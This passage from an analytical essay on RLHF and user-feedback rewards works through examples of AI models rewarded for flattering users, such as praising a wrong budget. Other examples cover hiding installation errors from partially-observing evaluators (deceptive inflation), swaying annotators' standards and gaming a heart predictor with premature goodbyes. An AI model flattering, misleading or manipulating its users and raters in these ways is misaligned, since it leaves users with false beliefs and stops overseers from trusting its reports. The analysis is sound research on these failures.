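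The causal definition seems to give the better answer here, since the assistant isn't rewarded for upsetting her, but it can also be too narrow. A company might collect thousands of participants' ratings at v = 0.7, train a program to predict them from the assistant's text alone, and then freeze the program. The program would give praise about 0.56 and correction about 0.51. A policy trained on these scores would praise mistaken budgets, as it would if users rated it live, and the same number of people would leave pleased with a bad budget. Yet there is no causal path from this user's feelings to the score. If praise didn't please her, the frozen program would still give it 0.56. Everitt and colleagues' test therefore finds no instrumental control incentive, while the comparison with inaction does find an incentive for influence. The effect of pleasing people on their ratings is already built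 into the scoring rule, so it no longer appears as an arrow in the diagram.

Definition 17 can also find an incentive where Carroll and colleagues' definition finds none. Suppose a user arrives delighted with her budget and will stay pleased with probability 0.8 if the assistant leaves the subject alone. The assistant can either leave it alone or correct the mistake, and her score depends only on whether she is pleased. The best policy is to say nothing about the salary, so her state follows its natural course and Carroll and colleagues' definition finds no incentive for influence. Definition 17 does find an incentive on her feelings, because feeling as she would after a correction would lower the expected score from 0.8 to 0.3. A reward that depends on the person can therefore favor keeping her as she is, in this case with a false belief that an honest answer would have changed.

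The causal definition excludes accidental changes. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training objectives that leave out the causal path through the person, and they acknowledge that this approach relies on accidental changes being mostly harmless. They call parts of the world "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage deliberately. Removing the incentive to control something delicate makes it safe only if it is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling and even being used as a mallet.

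Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that people's political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think for themselves and influences pull them in many directions, but they say that proving a system stable is an open problem. Carroll and colleagues are more doubtful, and point out that the simulated recommender system in Farquhar and colleagues' paper doesn't look stable. The mental state of a distressed person talking to a chatbot late at night probably isn't very stable either.

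The wider definition is also hard to apply, because it requires deciding what counts as doing nothing. In one example about a recommender, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the default, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Choosing a default is harder for a conversational assistant, because silence is an action when someone has just asked for help, and "I can't help with that" may change a person's mood more than a bland answer would. In the budget example, the probability of 0.5 for a user whom the assistant ignores was made up, and a different number could change the verdicts. If it were 0.3, correcting the user would no longer count as influence on her feelings.

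### Teaching and comfort change people too

One objection is that an incentive to change people is not always a fault. A good teacher changes what pupils believe, and a good friend changes how people feel. Bo and colleagues' emotional-support assistant is meant to change how people feel, and Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

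The four premises show that the score rewards changing the person, but they don't show that this is a fault, because the change could be good for her. The budget example had only two replies, praise and a blunt correction, but a real assistant has more. It could correct the mistake tactfully, saying that the budget is well organised and that one salary appears twice. Suppose this reply has a quality of 1 and pleases the participant with probability 0.6, so that its expected score is 1 − 0.4v. At v = 0.7 it earns 0.72, more than either of the other replies. It beats the blunt correction for every v above zero and the praise for every v below 5/6. Between those values, the score still rewards the assistant for changing how the participant feels, but the reply that scores highest is a tactful correction. Above 5/6, flattery scores highest again.

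The score alone can't distinguish these cases, because it adds the same v whether she is pleased to have found the error or pleased to be told there isn't one. A tutor's reward has the same problem. Suppose that teaching fractions properly leaves a pupil confident with probability 0.6 and able to pass a test next week with probability 0.7. Telling him he has already mastered them leaves him confident with probability 0.8 and able to pass with probability 0.2. A reward for confidence favours the reassurance, while a reward for passing the test favours the teaching. Both rewards encourage the tutor to change the pupil's mental state, which includes what he knows as well as how he feels. Most parents would want the tutor to be rewarded for the test result.

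Rewarding only good changes to a person would require a list of which changes are good. Farquhar and colleagues call listing the desirable user preferences an "unenviable task" and give several reasons why it may not be possible. There may be no agreed ranking of a person's possible states, as with political views, and even where people agree on a ranking, they may not trust the designers to describe it.

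The mathematics doesn't supply the answer either. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but once they have won him over, he wants more. Another example has the same formal structure, but in it an AI personal trainer nudges a tired person who, once energised, is glad of the nudges. Carroll and colleagues mark the policy of always influencing Bob as undesirable, but they mark the trainer's policy of always nudging as hard to assess.

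## What has to stay fixed in a fixed evaluator

The fixed evaluator in the budget example scored only the quality of the assistant's text. A program can do that without having feelings. A human annotator forms beliefs as she reads, and she may be bored or upset by her fortieth transcript of the day. If "fixed" meant that an evaluator's mental state never changes, no human annotator would qualify.

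Suppose an annotator reads a transcript in which an assistant tells a user that it has cancelled his gym membership. It hasn't, but the annotator can't see the gym's records, so she gives full marks. The assistant has misled her, but she still scores the way she always has and would give the same transcript the same marks tomorrow.

Another assistant keeps remarking across its transcripts that confirmation numbers waste everyone's time. After reading a few dozen of these remarks, the rater stops taking off marks when a confirmation number is missing, so the assistant has changed how she scores later transcripts. She may also become stricter in a week when she sleeps badly, but neither assistant caused that drift.

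Only the change that carries over to later transcripts can give a policy an incentive to change how the evaluator scores. Write k for the annotator's mental state when she opens a transcript, to keep it apart from the user's h, and s(τ, k) for the score she ends up giving. Her average score for a transcript is

f(τ) = Σ_k P(k) s(τ, k)

Whatever the evaluator comes to believe while reading is already part of s. So f is a fixed rule, as the definition of a transcript-dependent reward requires, provided that P(k) doesn't depend on the policy. This means a fixed evaluator has to start each transcript in a state that doesn't depend on the policy. Her state can still differ from day to day and change a lot while she reads.

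Suppose one annotator reads two transcripts in a sitting. An assistant that supplies confirmation numbers scores 0.6 on each, for a total of 1.2. An assistant that disparages them scores 0.5 on the first transcript, while she still wants the number, and 0.8 on the second, after she has come to prefer replies without one, for a total of 1.3. If each transcript went to a new annotator, the second assistant would score 0.5 both times, and its total of 1.0 would be lower than the first assistant's 1.2.

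As with users' ratings, the policy benefits only if training credits it with the later score. That could happen if a company assigned each of two candidate models its own team of annotators and kept the model with the higher average rating.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An annotator who reads a log usually can't check what the assistant did elsewhere, for instance on the user's computer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF teaches a policy in that case. In their model, each run of the environment has a true return G, but the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file. Her belief B(s | o) is the probability she gives to each run s that could lie behind what she saw. She scores the average return under that belief:

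G_obs = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s)

Standard training treats the rater's scores as if she had seen everything. The policy therefore learns to maximize J_obs, the average of G_obs, instead of J, the average true return.

In one of their examples, an assistant asked to install a software package can install it normally, skip it, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a failure with a hidden error −6 (because the user will struggle to find out what went wrong), and skipping 0. Installing normally is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.

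A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant hides errors. But after a hidden failure, the log doesn't mention the package, just as if the assistant had skipped it. If the evaluator thinks there is a 0.25 chance that a failure was hidden when she sees such a log, she scores it 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5. Hiding errors then earns 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 2.25 on average, compared with 1 for installing normally, so the policy learns to hide errors.

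Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G_obs falls short of G, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. Here, hiding errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 2.25 (4.5 in half the runs and 0 in the rest) and J_obs from 1 to 2.25. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

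Overjustification is a lower average underestimation error combined with a lower true return, J. The policy gives the evaluator information that does more harm than good. Suppose a package always installs successfully, but the normal log doesn't show this, and a verbose log shows it in pages of output that the user would rather not have. The quiet installation has a true return of 6 and the verbose one 5. If the evaluator thinks the normal log is equally likely to mean that the assistant installed the package or skipped the job, she scores it 3, so the policy learns to be verbose. The underestimation error falls from 3 to 0, and the true return falls from 6 to 5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time for next steps.

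Assuming that a given run always produces the same observation, they prove that if this kind of training replaces the best policy with a worse one that looks better, the new policy must show at least one of these faults. J_obs minus J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from the best policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the gap grows, which can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

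Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator is "stateless", so this argument doesn't involve changing her, and part of the problem is that she stays the same. In the installation example, hiding errors scores higher only while she gives hidden failure a probability below 2/3. If she discovered the trick, she would become more suspicious, and installing normally would score higher. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would give correct scores on average, but that evaluator's starting state depends on the policy. Statelessness stops a policy from changing the evaluator for the worse, but it also stops her from learning what the policy does.

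A developer who knows what the evaluator believes can correct for it by treating her score as a score for the runs she had in mind. In four small simulated tests, standard training never found the truly best policy, while training that used her beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that the feedback would be too ambiguous. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) extend the theory to evaluators who see everything but misjudge it, such as someone reading a flawed proof. They cite an early experiment in which evaluators watching a video thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew this could treat their praise as praise for grasping. The hard part is knowing what evaluators believe,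 and Lang and Forré have so far only proposed using large AI models to represent those beliefs.

### Has training on annotators' judgements taught models to mislead?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems, because a program can check the answers to both. People then judged answers from before and after training. Wen and colleagues reported that on both tasks, approval rose more than correctness and people accepted more of the wrong answers, which suggests that the training taught the models to mislead. In one comparison, which *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reproduces, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8.

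Other researchers later examined the code and concluded that bugs probably explained much of the result. For the story questions, the training code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), so in most cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without any of the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When the researchers re-ran the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model, and prompted it to reason before answering. This time, correctness rose along with the reward.

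It is still unclear how much of the original result came from the missing text. When the critics took the text away again but kept their other changes, correctness was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompt must also have mattered. The critics re-ran the story task with only one of its two reward models and didn't repeat the human judging. They also found that the code cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but didn't retrain on those.

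Wen and colleagues replied that truncating long inputs is common, and that withholding the story imitates human raters who have no time to check it. Their setup is a fair model of an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. But the original paper presented it as standard practice, and a company that noticed its model couldn't see the stories would presumably fix that. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a model will learn to bluff when neither it nor its judge can check the answer, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training on annotators' judgements leads to bluffing.

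*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines the decisions people made after talking to an assistant in a marketplace. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, harmed those decisions about equally. After RLHF, paltering did more harm than before. But these people had taken part in the conversations, so the result is weak evidence about outside annotators.

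### Drift that the policy didn't cause

Annotators' scores may also shift because of their working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that long exposure to distressing material could lead annotators to prefer replies that validate feelings immediately and put off practical advice. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and they have no direct evidence that strain has affected preference ratings.

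A large workforce wouldn't cancel out a bias caused by a change in some annotators' mental state. If a fraction f of the ratings come from annotators in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of preferring a certain reply by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a preference of 50% becomes 53%, however many annotators there are. A reward model that fitted these ratings exactly would raise the favoured reply's score by about 0.12 relative to the alternative.

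Training the policy can enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, the odds of the favoured reply grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the factor is about 3.3. Nobody has measured f or δ, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. One is that annotators favor unconditional validation more as they see more distressing material. Only someone with a company's rater records could test this. Another is that the validating style appears mostly in models' replies to prompts about distress or loneliness and hardly at all in replies to neutral prompts.

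They also plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model. For the pilot to succeed, the difference between stages must have an effect size above 0.3 and remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The pilot would test whether their measures work, but even a positive result wouldn't show that the annotators' state caused the difference.

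Drift like this would act like the weather in the budget example. A policy would learn to suit strained annotators, but training would not reward it for straining them. It could be rewarded for that if its own replies caused the strain and training credited it with the later ratings.

### What raters believe before they start

Two experiments have changed raters' beliefs before they gave feedback and measured the effect. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed one group a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, another group a video of it crashing, and a control group neither. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Of 259 people, 146 passed the quality checks. The final analysis used 46 people per group and included only the answers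 they gave with extreme confidence.

People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). This means that if you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious of the two 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

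A rater can sensibly take the driver's ability into account, since a short road along a cliff edge suits only a driver who never slips. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that moved at random half the time in a small grid with cliffs. Training on the preferences of a simulated rater who knew about the random moves gave an average return of −7.4, against −8.5 with a rater who assumed perfect control. But when the agent moved at random only a tenth of the time, the rater who assumed perfect control produced the better policy.

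In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomized trial with 211 people, nearly all from one university. Participants judged planned routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Some read that the ground was stable, and others read that it was slippery. Nobody saw the elf move. Participants gave feedback by choosing between routes, correcting them, and placing obstacles that forced a new plan.

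The instructions changed how likely participants thought the elf was to slip, which predicted their feedback. This indirect effect averaged 0.46 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65) and did not detectably differ between the kinds of feedback. The instructions also had a direct effect on feedback that the measure of understanding didn't explain. The instructions were blunter than most real misunderstandings, so effects outside the laboratory may be smaller.

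In both studies the experimenters changed the raters, so neither study shows a policy learning to change them. They do show that k can affect the score when the behaviour and the goal stay the same. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters examples of the current policy's behaviour between rounds of training, to keep their beliefs accurate. That should improve the ratings, but it also makes the rater's starting state depend on the policy. If training credited the policy with the ratings that followed, the policy could earn more reward by looking capable in the examples.

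### Persuasion within a single transcript

Carroll and colleagues make it harder to separate misleading an annotator from changing her standards. They interpret standard RLHF as similar to an objective that uses the standards a person ends up with, because annotators judge replies after reading them. Training may then lead a model to persuade annotators by any available means, including flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information.

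Suppose a reply convinces an annotator that medical advice needs no sources. She gives it top marks, then returns to her old view by the next morning. She meets the condition for a fixed evaluator, since she starts the next transcript in the same state as before. But while she was rating the reply, the policy had changed what she considered a good answer, and it scored higher because of that. If we apply the definition of an incentive to change the person to the annotator instead of the user, the reward creates such an incentive.

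The condition removes the incentive to make lasting changes in the evaluator, but not the incentive to win over whoever is reading. Freezing a reward model doesn't help if it learned from annotators whom earlier replies had won over, just as freezing one didn't help with participants' ratings in the budget example. The two kinds of reward are therefore cleanly separate only with respect to the user's mental state, and only if that state doesn't affect the score through the user's own replies. How easily flattery addressed to a user sways an outside annotator would need to be measured.

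### Retraining with the same annotators

A developer may collect ratings in rounds and retrain the policy after each one. Annotators who return for a new round will have spent weeks reading replies from earlier versions of the policy, so their mental state at the start of the round may well depend on what those versions wrote. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the general problem of an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximize it.

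Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is easier, so the child would earn 10 under the banker's reward function and only 1 under the doctor's. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either of them reveals an answer that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this process uninfluenceable because the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions can only provide evidence about those facts.

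If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this riggable, because the agent's policy changes which reward function it can expect to end up with. The child gets more reward by asking the mother even if doing so loses a point under both reward functions, since 10 − 1 is more than 1.

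A process can be unriggable but still open to influence. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play White or Black at chess, and the agent will earn a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the point if the other side wins instead. Its reward has a one-half chance of favouring White either way, so the swap doesn't change the reward function on average. But the agent gains from the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

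In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor" if asked, the agent learned not to ask. It stayed formally undecided, pursued the banker's money, and valued this at 4.9, although the correct reward function gave it −0.1.

When annotators have settled standards, their ratings reveal what they already wanted. Others may still be making up their minds, for example about how often an assistant should admit uncertainty. If early replies lead them to prefer whatever style is easiest for the policy to produce, later reward models will reward that style. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while it runs, and repeated rounds of annotation seem to fit that description.

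If a policy's only reward in each round is the score from a frozen reward model, it has no incentive to manipulate the next round. The annotators' standards may still change, and new ratings may not reveal the change. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining a reward model doesn't necessarily undo a system's influence, because people whose preferences the system has changed may ask for more of the same.

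As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the agent's reward on a hypothetical. They imagine telling it to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that doesn't change what would have been there otherwise. For annotators, the closest practical equivalent is probably to recruit new people for each round who haven't read the policy's replies. They would have less experience, and the policy could mislead them as easily as it misled the first group.

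## User replies in the transcript as a route for the person's mental state

New annotators in each round start out uninfluenced by the policy's earlier replies, but the transcripts they score still contain the users' messages. If the assistant has changed a user's mood, the user's next message may show it, and the mood then affects the score if the annotator gives that message any weight.

Take the user with the faulty budget again. As before, a correction (quality 1) pleases her with probability 0.3 and praise (quality 0) with probability 0.8. This time she doesn't rate the assistant. She writes one more message, and a judge who has never spoken to her scores the log. If she is pleased, she says thanks with probability 0.9. If she isn't, she says it out of politeness with probability 0.2. The probabilities of thanks are

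after a correction: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

after praise: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The judge gives w points for thanks and 1 − w for the quality of the assistant's message, where w is a weight and not the task situation. The expected scores are

correct: (1 − w) + 0.41w = 1 − 0.59w

praise: 0.76w

When the weight w is above 1/1.35, or about 0.74, the best policy praises a budget that is wrong. Praise scores higher because pleased users say thanks more often, and their thanks appear in the transcript. This happens even though the judge is a fixed evaluator whose score depends only on the transcript.

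The threshold is higher here than when the user scored the reply herself (2/3), because thanks is a noisy sign of pleasure. Praise raises the probability that she is pleased by 0.5, and being pleased raises the probability that she says thanks by 0.7, so praise raises the probability of thanks by 0.35. If pleased users always said thanks and nobody else did, the threshold would be 2/3 again. If people said thanks equally often in any mood, praise would earn no extra reward.

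The example requires a weight as high as 0.74 on a polite word because it assumes that the judge always notices the extra salary. If she misses it half the time and then gives the praise full marks for quality, praise gets a higher reward whenever w is above 0.59. If she never notices it, any weight on thanks is enough.

Judges count thanks because people usually thank an assistant for good help, but in this example thanks are a sign of bad help. If the assistant corrects half of the budgets and praises the other half, only 35% of the thanks follow a correction.

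### A fixed rule that matches the participant's ratings

This judge gave weight to thanks by choice, but the fixed rule f̄(τ) = Σ_h P(h | τ) g(τ, h) must match the participant's own ratings on average. The match depends on P(h | τ) being the same for every policy, which has a short proof.

Suppose the assistant sends n messages. The user starts in state h₁ and writes x₁. After each message a_t she moves to state h_{t+1} and writes x_{t+1}. Leaving out the task situation as before, the probability of a transcript together with a sequence of mental states is the product of two parts:

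A(τ) = π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) ⋯ π(a_n | s_n)

B(τ, h₁, …, h_{n+1}) = P(h₁, x₁) · T(h₂ | h₁, a₁) · O(x₂ | h₂, a₁) ⋯ T(h_{n+1} | h_n, a_n) · O(x_{n+1} | h_{n+1}, a_n)

A is the probability that the policy π writes these messages, each given the history s_t before it. B describes the state people arrive in, how messages change them and what they then write. The policy appears only in A, which contains no mental states because the policy's only input is the transcript.

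Adding up B over every mental state except the last gives B(τ, h), where h is the final state. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(h | τ) = A(τ) B(τ, h) / Σ_h′ A(τ) B(τ, h′) = B(τ, h) / Σ_h′ B(τ, h′)

A(τ) cancels, and the policy with it. The expected return from the participant's ratings is therefore

Σ_τ P_π(τ) Σ_h P(h | τ) g(τ, h) = Σ_τ P_π(τ) f̄(τ)

where P_π(τ) is how often the policy produces each transcript. The right-hand side is the expected return from a program that sees only the log.

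Counting conversations shows why the cancellation happens. Suppose one assistant praises 900 of 1,000 budgets and another praises 100 of 1,000. Users thank the first assistant for its praise 684 times, and 648 of those users are pleased. Users thank the second 76 times, and 72 of them are pleased. In both cases, about 94.7% of the users who said thanks after praise were pleased. The first assistant produces that transcript more often, but the transcript is equally good evidence that the user is pleased whichever assistant produced it.

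At v = 0.7, the participant's rating is 0.3 times the quality, plus 0.7 if she is pleased. There are four possible transcripts:

| Assistant's message | User's reply | Probability of that reply | Probability that she is pleased | Matching score f̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Thanks | 0.41 | 0.659 | 0.761 |
| Correction | No thanks | 0.59 | 0.051 | 0.336 |
| Praise | Thanks | 0.76 | 0.947 | 0.663 |
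| Praise | No thanks | 0.24 | 0.333 | 0.233 |

For a correction followed by thanks, for instance, the score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.659 = 0.761. The averages are

correct: 0.41 × 0.761 + 0.59 × 0.336 = 0.51

praise: 0.76 × 0.663 + 0.24 × 0.233 = 0.56

These are the expected scores the participant gave when she rated the replies herself.

Praise earns more than a correction on average, because it makes the user more likely to say thanks, and transcripts with thanks score higher. But a correction scores about 0.10 more than praise among transcripts in which she says thanks, and also among those in which she doesn't. An auditor who compared only transcripts with the same user reply would therefore wrongly conclude that the program favours honesty.

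A reward model trained to predict participants' ratings learns an approximation of f̄, since the average rating for a given transcript is the prediction with the smallest squared error. It therefore creates the same incentive as the ratings. Making the model more accurate doesn't remove this incentive, because a more accurate model also better predicts how much flattery raises ratings.

### What the log leaves out

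The proof holds only if the log contains everything the assistant does to the user. Suppose the assistant speaks aloud and the log records only the words. A correction leaves the user pleased with probability 0.3 if the voice is flat, as before, but 0.5 if it is warm. The two can produce identical logs. When she says thanks after a correction, she is pleased with probability 0.66 if the voice was flat and 0.82 if it was warm, so P(h | τ) now depends on which voice the policy uses.

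A program that learned its scores from flat-voiced corrections would give warm corrections 0.57 on average, while the user would give them 0.65. Both gave flat corrections 0.51, so the program's reward for warmth is 0.06 and the user's would be 0.14. The program rewards warmth only because the user says thanks more often after warm corrections. An action outside the chat can cause the same mismatch, for instance if an assistant with access to her email deletes an overdraft warning before she reads it.

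The match can also fail if the assistant perceives something the log doesn't record. An assistant that hears irritation in people's voices might praise only the irritated ones. The same written transcript would then be evidence of a different mood than if the assistant had chosen whom to praise at random. In the proof, A would contain information about h and would no longer cancel.

Finally, P(h₁, x₁) describes the people who start a conversation. If flattery brings back users who enjoy it, the policy changes who arrives and in what mood. A log that included earlier sessions would restore the match for returning users, but not for people who came because a friend recommended the assistant.

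In all these cases the program's incentive differs from the participant's, but it remains, because any part of her mood that shows in her replies can still raise the score.

### Predicted hearts and real ones

Meta's heart predictor shows how a participant's incentive can pass into a reward model that never receives the participant's answer. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples labelled by whether the user had put a heart on the assistant's reply, so users' reactions entered through the training data. When the predictor scores a reply, its input is that reply, the user's latest prompt and up to ten turns of earlier conversation, but not what the user wrote next. In this respect it resembles the frozen program in the budget example, which scored the assistant's text alone.

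During training, the policy wrote four candidate replies to a prompt, and the training procedure kept the one that scored best. No user reacted to any of them. Han and colleagues then tested three versions of the model on users, with at least a million prompts for each. All three used the same relative weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). The version with a weight of 0.1 on predicted hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

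The replies had become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The average score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% with the smaller weight and by 16% with the larger one. Han and colleagues found that the heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and considered it useful mainly for tone. The predictor also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal.

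The live test is strong evidence that a policy can raise participants' ratings through a scorer that sees only text, but weaker evidence that the policy changed how they felt. A participant may add a heart because a message cheered them up, or only because it looked like the kind of message people put hearts on.

The goodbyes show another limit of the match. In principle, f̄ has a correct value for every possible transcript, but a reward model is trained only on the transcripts in its data. In that data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Users often gave hearts as a closing gesture, so many of these goodbyes presumably came when the user was leaving anyway.

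After training on predicted hearts, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger one. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one high-scoring reply, the assistant answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the model trained with the larger weight replied with one goodbye after another.

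An exact f̄ would score an early goodbye by how people react to early goodbyes. The predictor was probably trained on few of them and scored them like well-timed ones. The policy then produced more of the messages that the predictor scored least reliably.

It is harder to tell how much this distorted the overall predictions. Across ten earlier models that Meta hadn't trained for hearts, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. For the two models trained on its scores, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, while hearts from live users rose by 9.7% and 28%. The predicted increases seem too high, but both fall within the 95% intervals for the live results, about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. The comparison is also rough because Han and colleagues had raised the share of hearts in the training data from about 0.1% to 10%, which changes the scale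 of the scores.

### Rewards computed from the user's next message

Other systems compute the reward directly from what the user says next. In an early example, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues collected about 46,000 exchanges between people and a set of small chatbots, and tried 30 ways of scoring them. They kept eight scores that tracked the users' upvotes and downvotes. One measured the sentiment of the user's reply, using a program trained to predict the emojis in tweets. Another counted laughter, such as "ha" and "lol".

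Jaques and colleagues trained new chatbots on the logs and tested them with 80 new people. The chatbots trained on a combination of the eight scores drew more positive sentiment and more laughter than a baseline chatbot without reinforcement learning. But people rated conversations with the two main versions lower, at 2.23 and 1.98 out of 7, compared with 2.65 for the baseline.

So a chatbot can get more of the replies its reward counts while people like the conversations less. This doesn't show that rewarding positive replies caused the lower ratings, because the trained chatbots also repeated themselves more, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the small amount of data, and six of the eight scores measured other things. In a separate comparison, chatbots trained only on user sentiment or only on laughter scored 2.60 and 2.53 respectively. With about 40 ratings each, these scores were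 too close to the baseline's to distinguish from it.

Jaques and colleagues describe the chatbots trained on laughter as "extremely supportive and cheerful" compared with the others. Among the chatbots trained on a single score, the one that drew the most positive reactions had been rewarded only for positive sentiment in its own messages. By Everitt and colleagues' causal definition, that score gave it no incentive to cheer anyone up, because users' feelings couldn't affect the score, so its users' good mood was a side effect. The differences between these chatbots were small, so the ranking may be due to chance.

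A much newer system resembles the judge in the budget example more closely. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a personal assistant while people use it. The judge is a language model that reads the assistant's message and what came next, which may be the user's reply or a tool's output, but not the request the assistant was answering. Its instructions are to give +1 if, for example, the user "moves on, says thanks", −1 if the user asks for a correction, rephrases the request or wants the assistant to try again, and 0 if the reply is ambiguous.

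The judge is supposed to decide whether the assistant did what the user wanted, but its evidence is mostly the user's reaction. For a question like the one about the budget, this puts w close to 1. The judge gives +1 when the user accepts false praise and moves on, and −1 when the assistant makes an accurate correction but the user wrongly insists that the two salaries are separate and tells it to redo its answer. Under the instructions, a request for a change always counts as negative feedback, which is sensible when the user wants a different tone or format but not when the user is mistaken.

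In real conversations, such a judge would respond to complaints more often than to thanks. Jin and colleagues sorted the messages in WildChat and found that messages that retried a request with feedback were about twenty times as common as praise. A policy trained on these reactions would mostly learn what stops people from objecting, which is often a correct answer but may also be a confident tone.

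The experiments in *OpenClaw-RL* couldn't show whether this happens, because language models with fixed preferences played the users. A student wanted homework solutions that didn't look as though an AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. They complained about visible features of the text, such as bold type or a grading response of fewer than 100 tokens. When all three used the same model, training on the judge's scores alone took about 14 sessions to meet their preferences, and adding written hints taken from the users' replies reduced this to about 10. The student's case shows a different problem with relying on satisfaction, because the student's thanks would reward the model for disguising where the homework came from.

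The simplest of these scorers is the keyword rule in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*. Words such as "thanks" and "continue" in the user's next message add up to 1 point, while words such as "incorrect" and "redo" subtract 1. The rule weakens the score if the topic has changed, since the message may then have little to do with the previous reply. Anyone can inspect such a rule, but in the budget example it would still create an incentive to give praise, because praise brings more thanks.

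The damage is limited because the language model stays frozen and the score adjusts only a numerical profile of each user. That profile influences which notes about the user's preferences the system adds to the prompt. The system can't learn a new way to flatter someone, but if a stored note said "be encouraging about my work", it could learn to retrieve that note more often.

In tests with simulated users, the keyword system solved 55.2% of tasks and a system that wrote itself summaries of earlier sessions solved 54.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. But users of the keyword system had to type about 7% less. Fewer complaints can therefore be a benefit even when the answers aren't correct more often. With real users, the same reduction could also mean that people had stopped checking the answers.

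### Learning from replies without maximising a score

A user's message can also tell the model what to change, instead of supplying a number to maximise. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have a model reconsider its own reply in the light of the user's next message. If x is the conversation so far, y the reply and o the user's next message, each token y_i of the reply receives the value

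A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_{<i}) / π(y_i | x, y_{<i}) ]

where y_{<i} is the part of the reply before that token. The value is positive if the model would have been more likely to write the token had it known what the user was going to say. Training then makes such tokens more likely and makes those with negative values less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, receives a full sentence and complains. The model learns to keep the "yes" and drop the rest.

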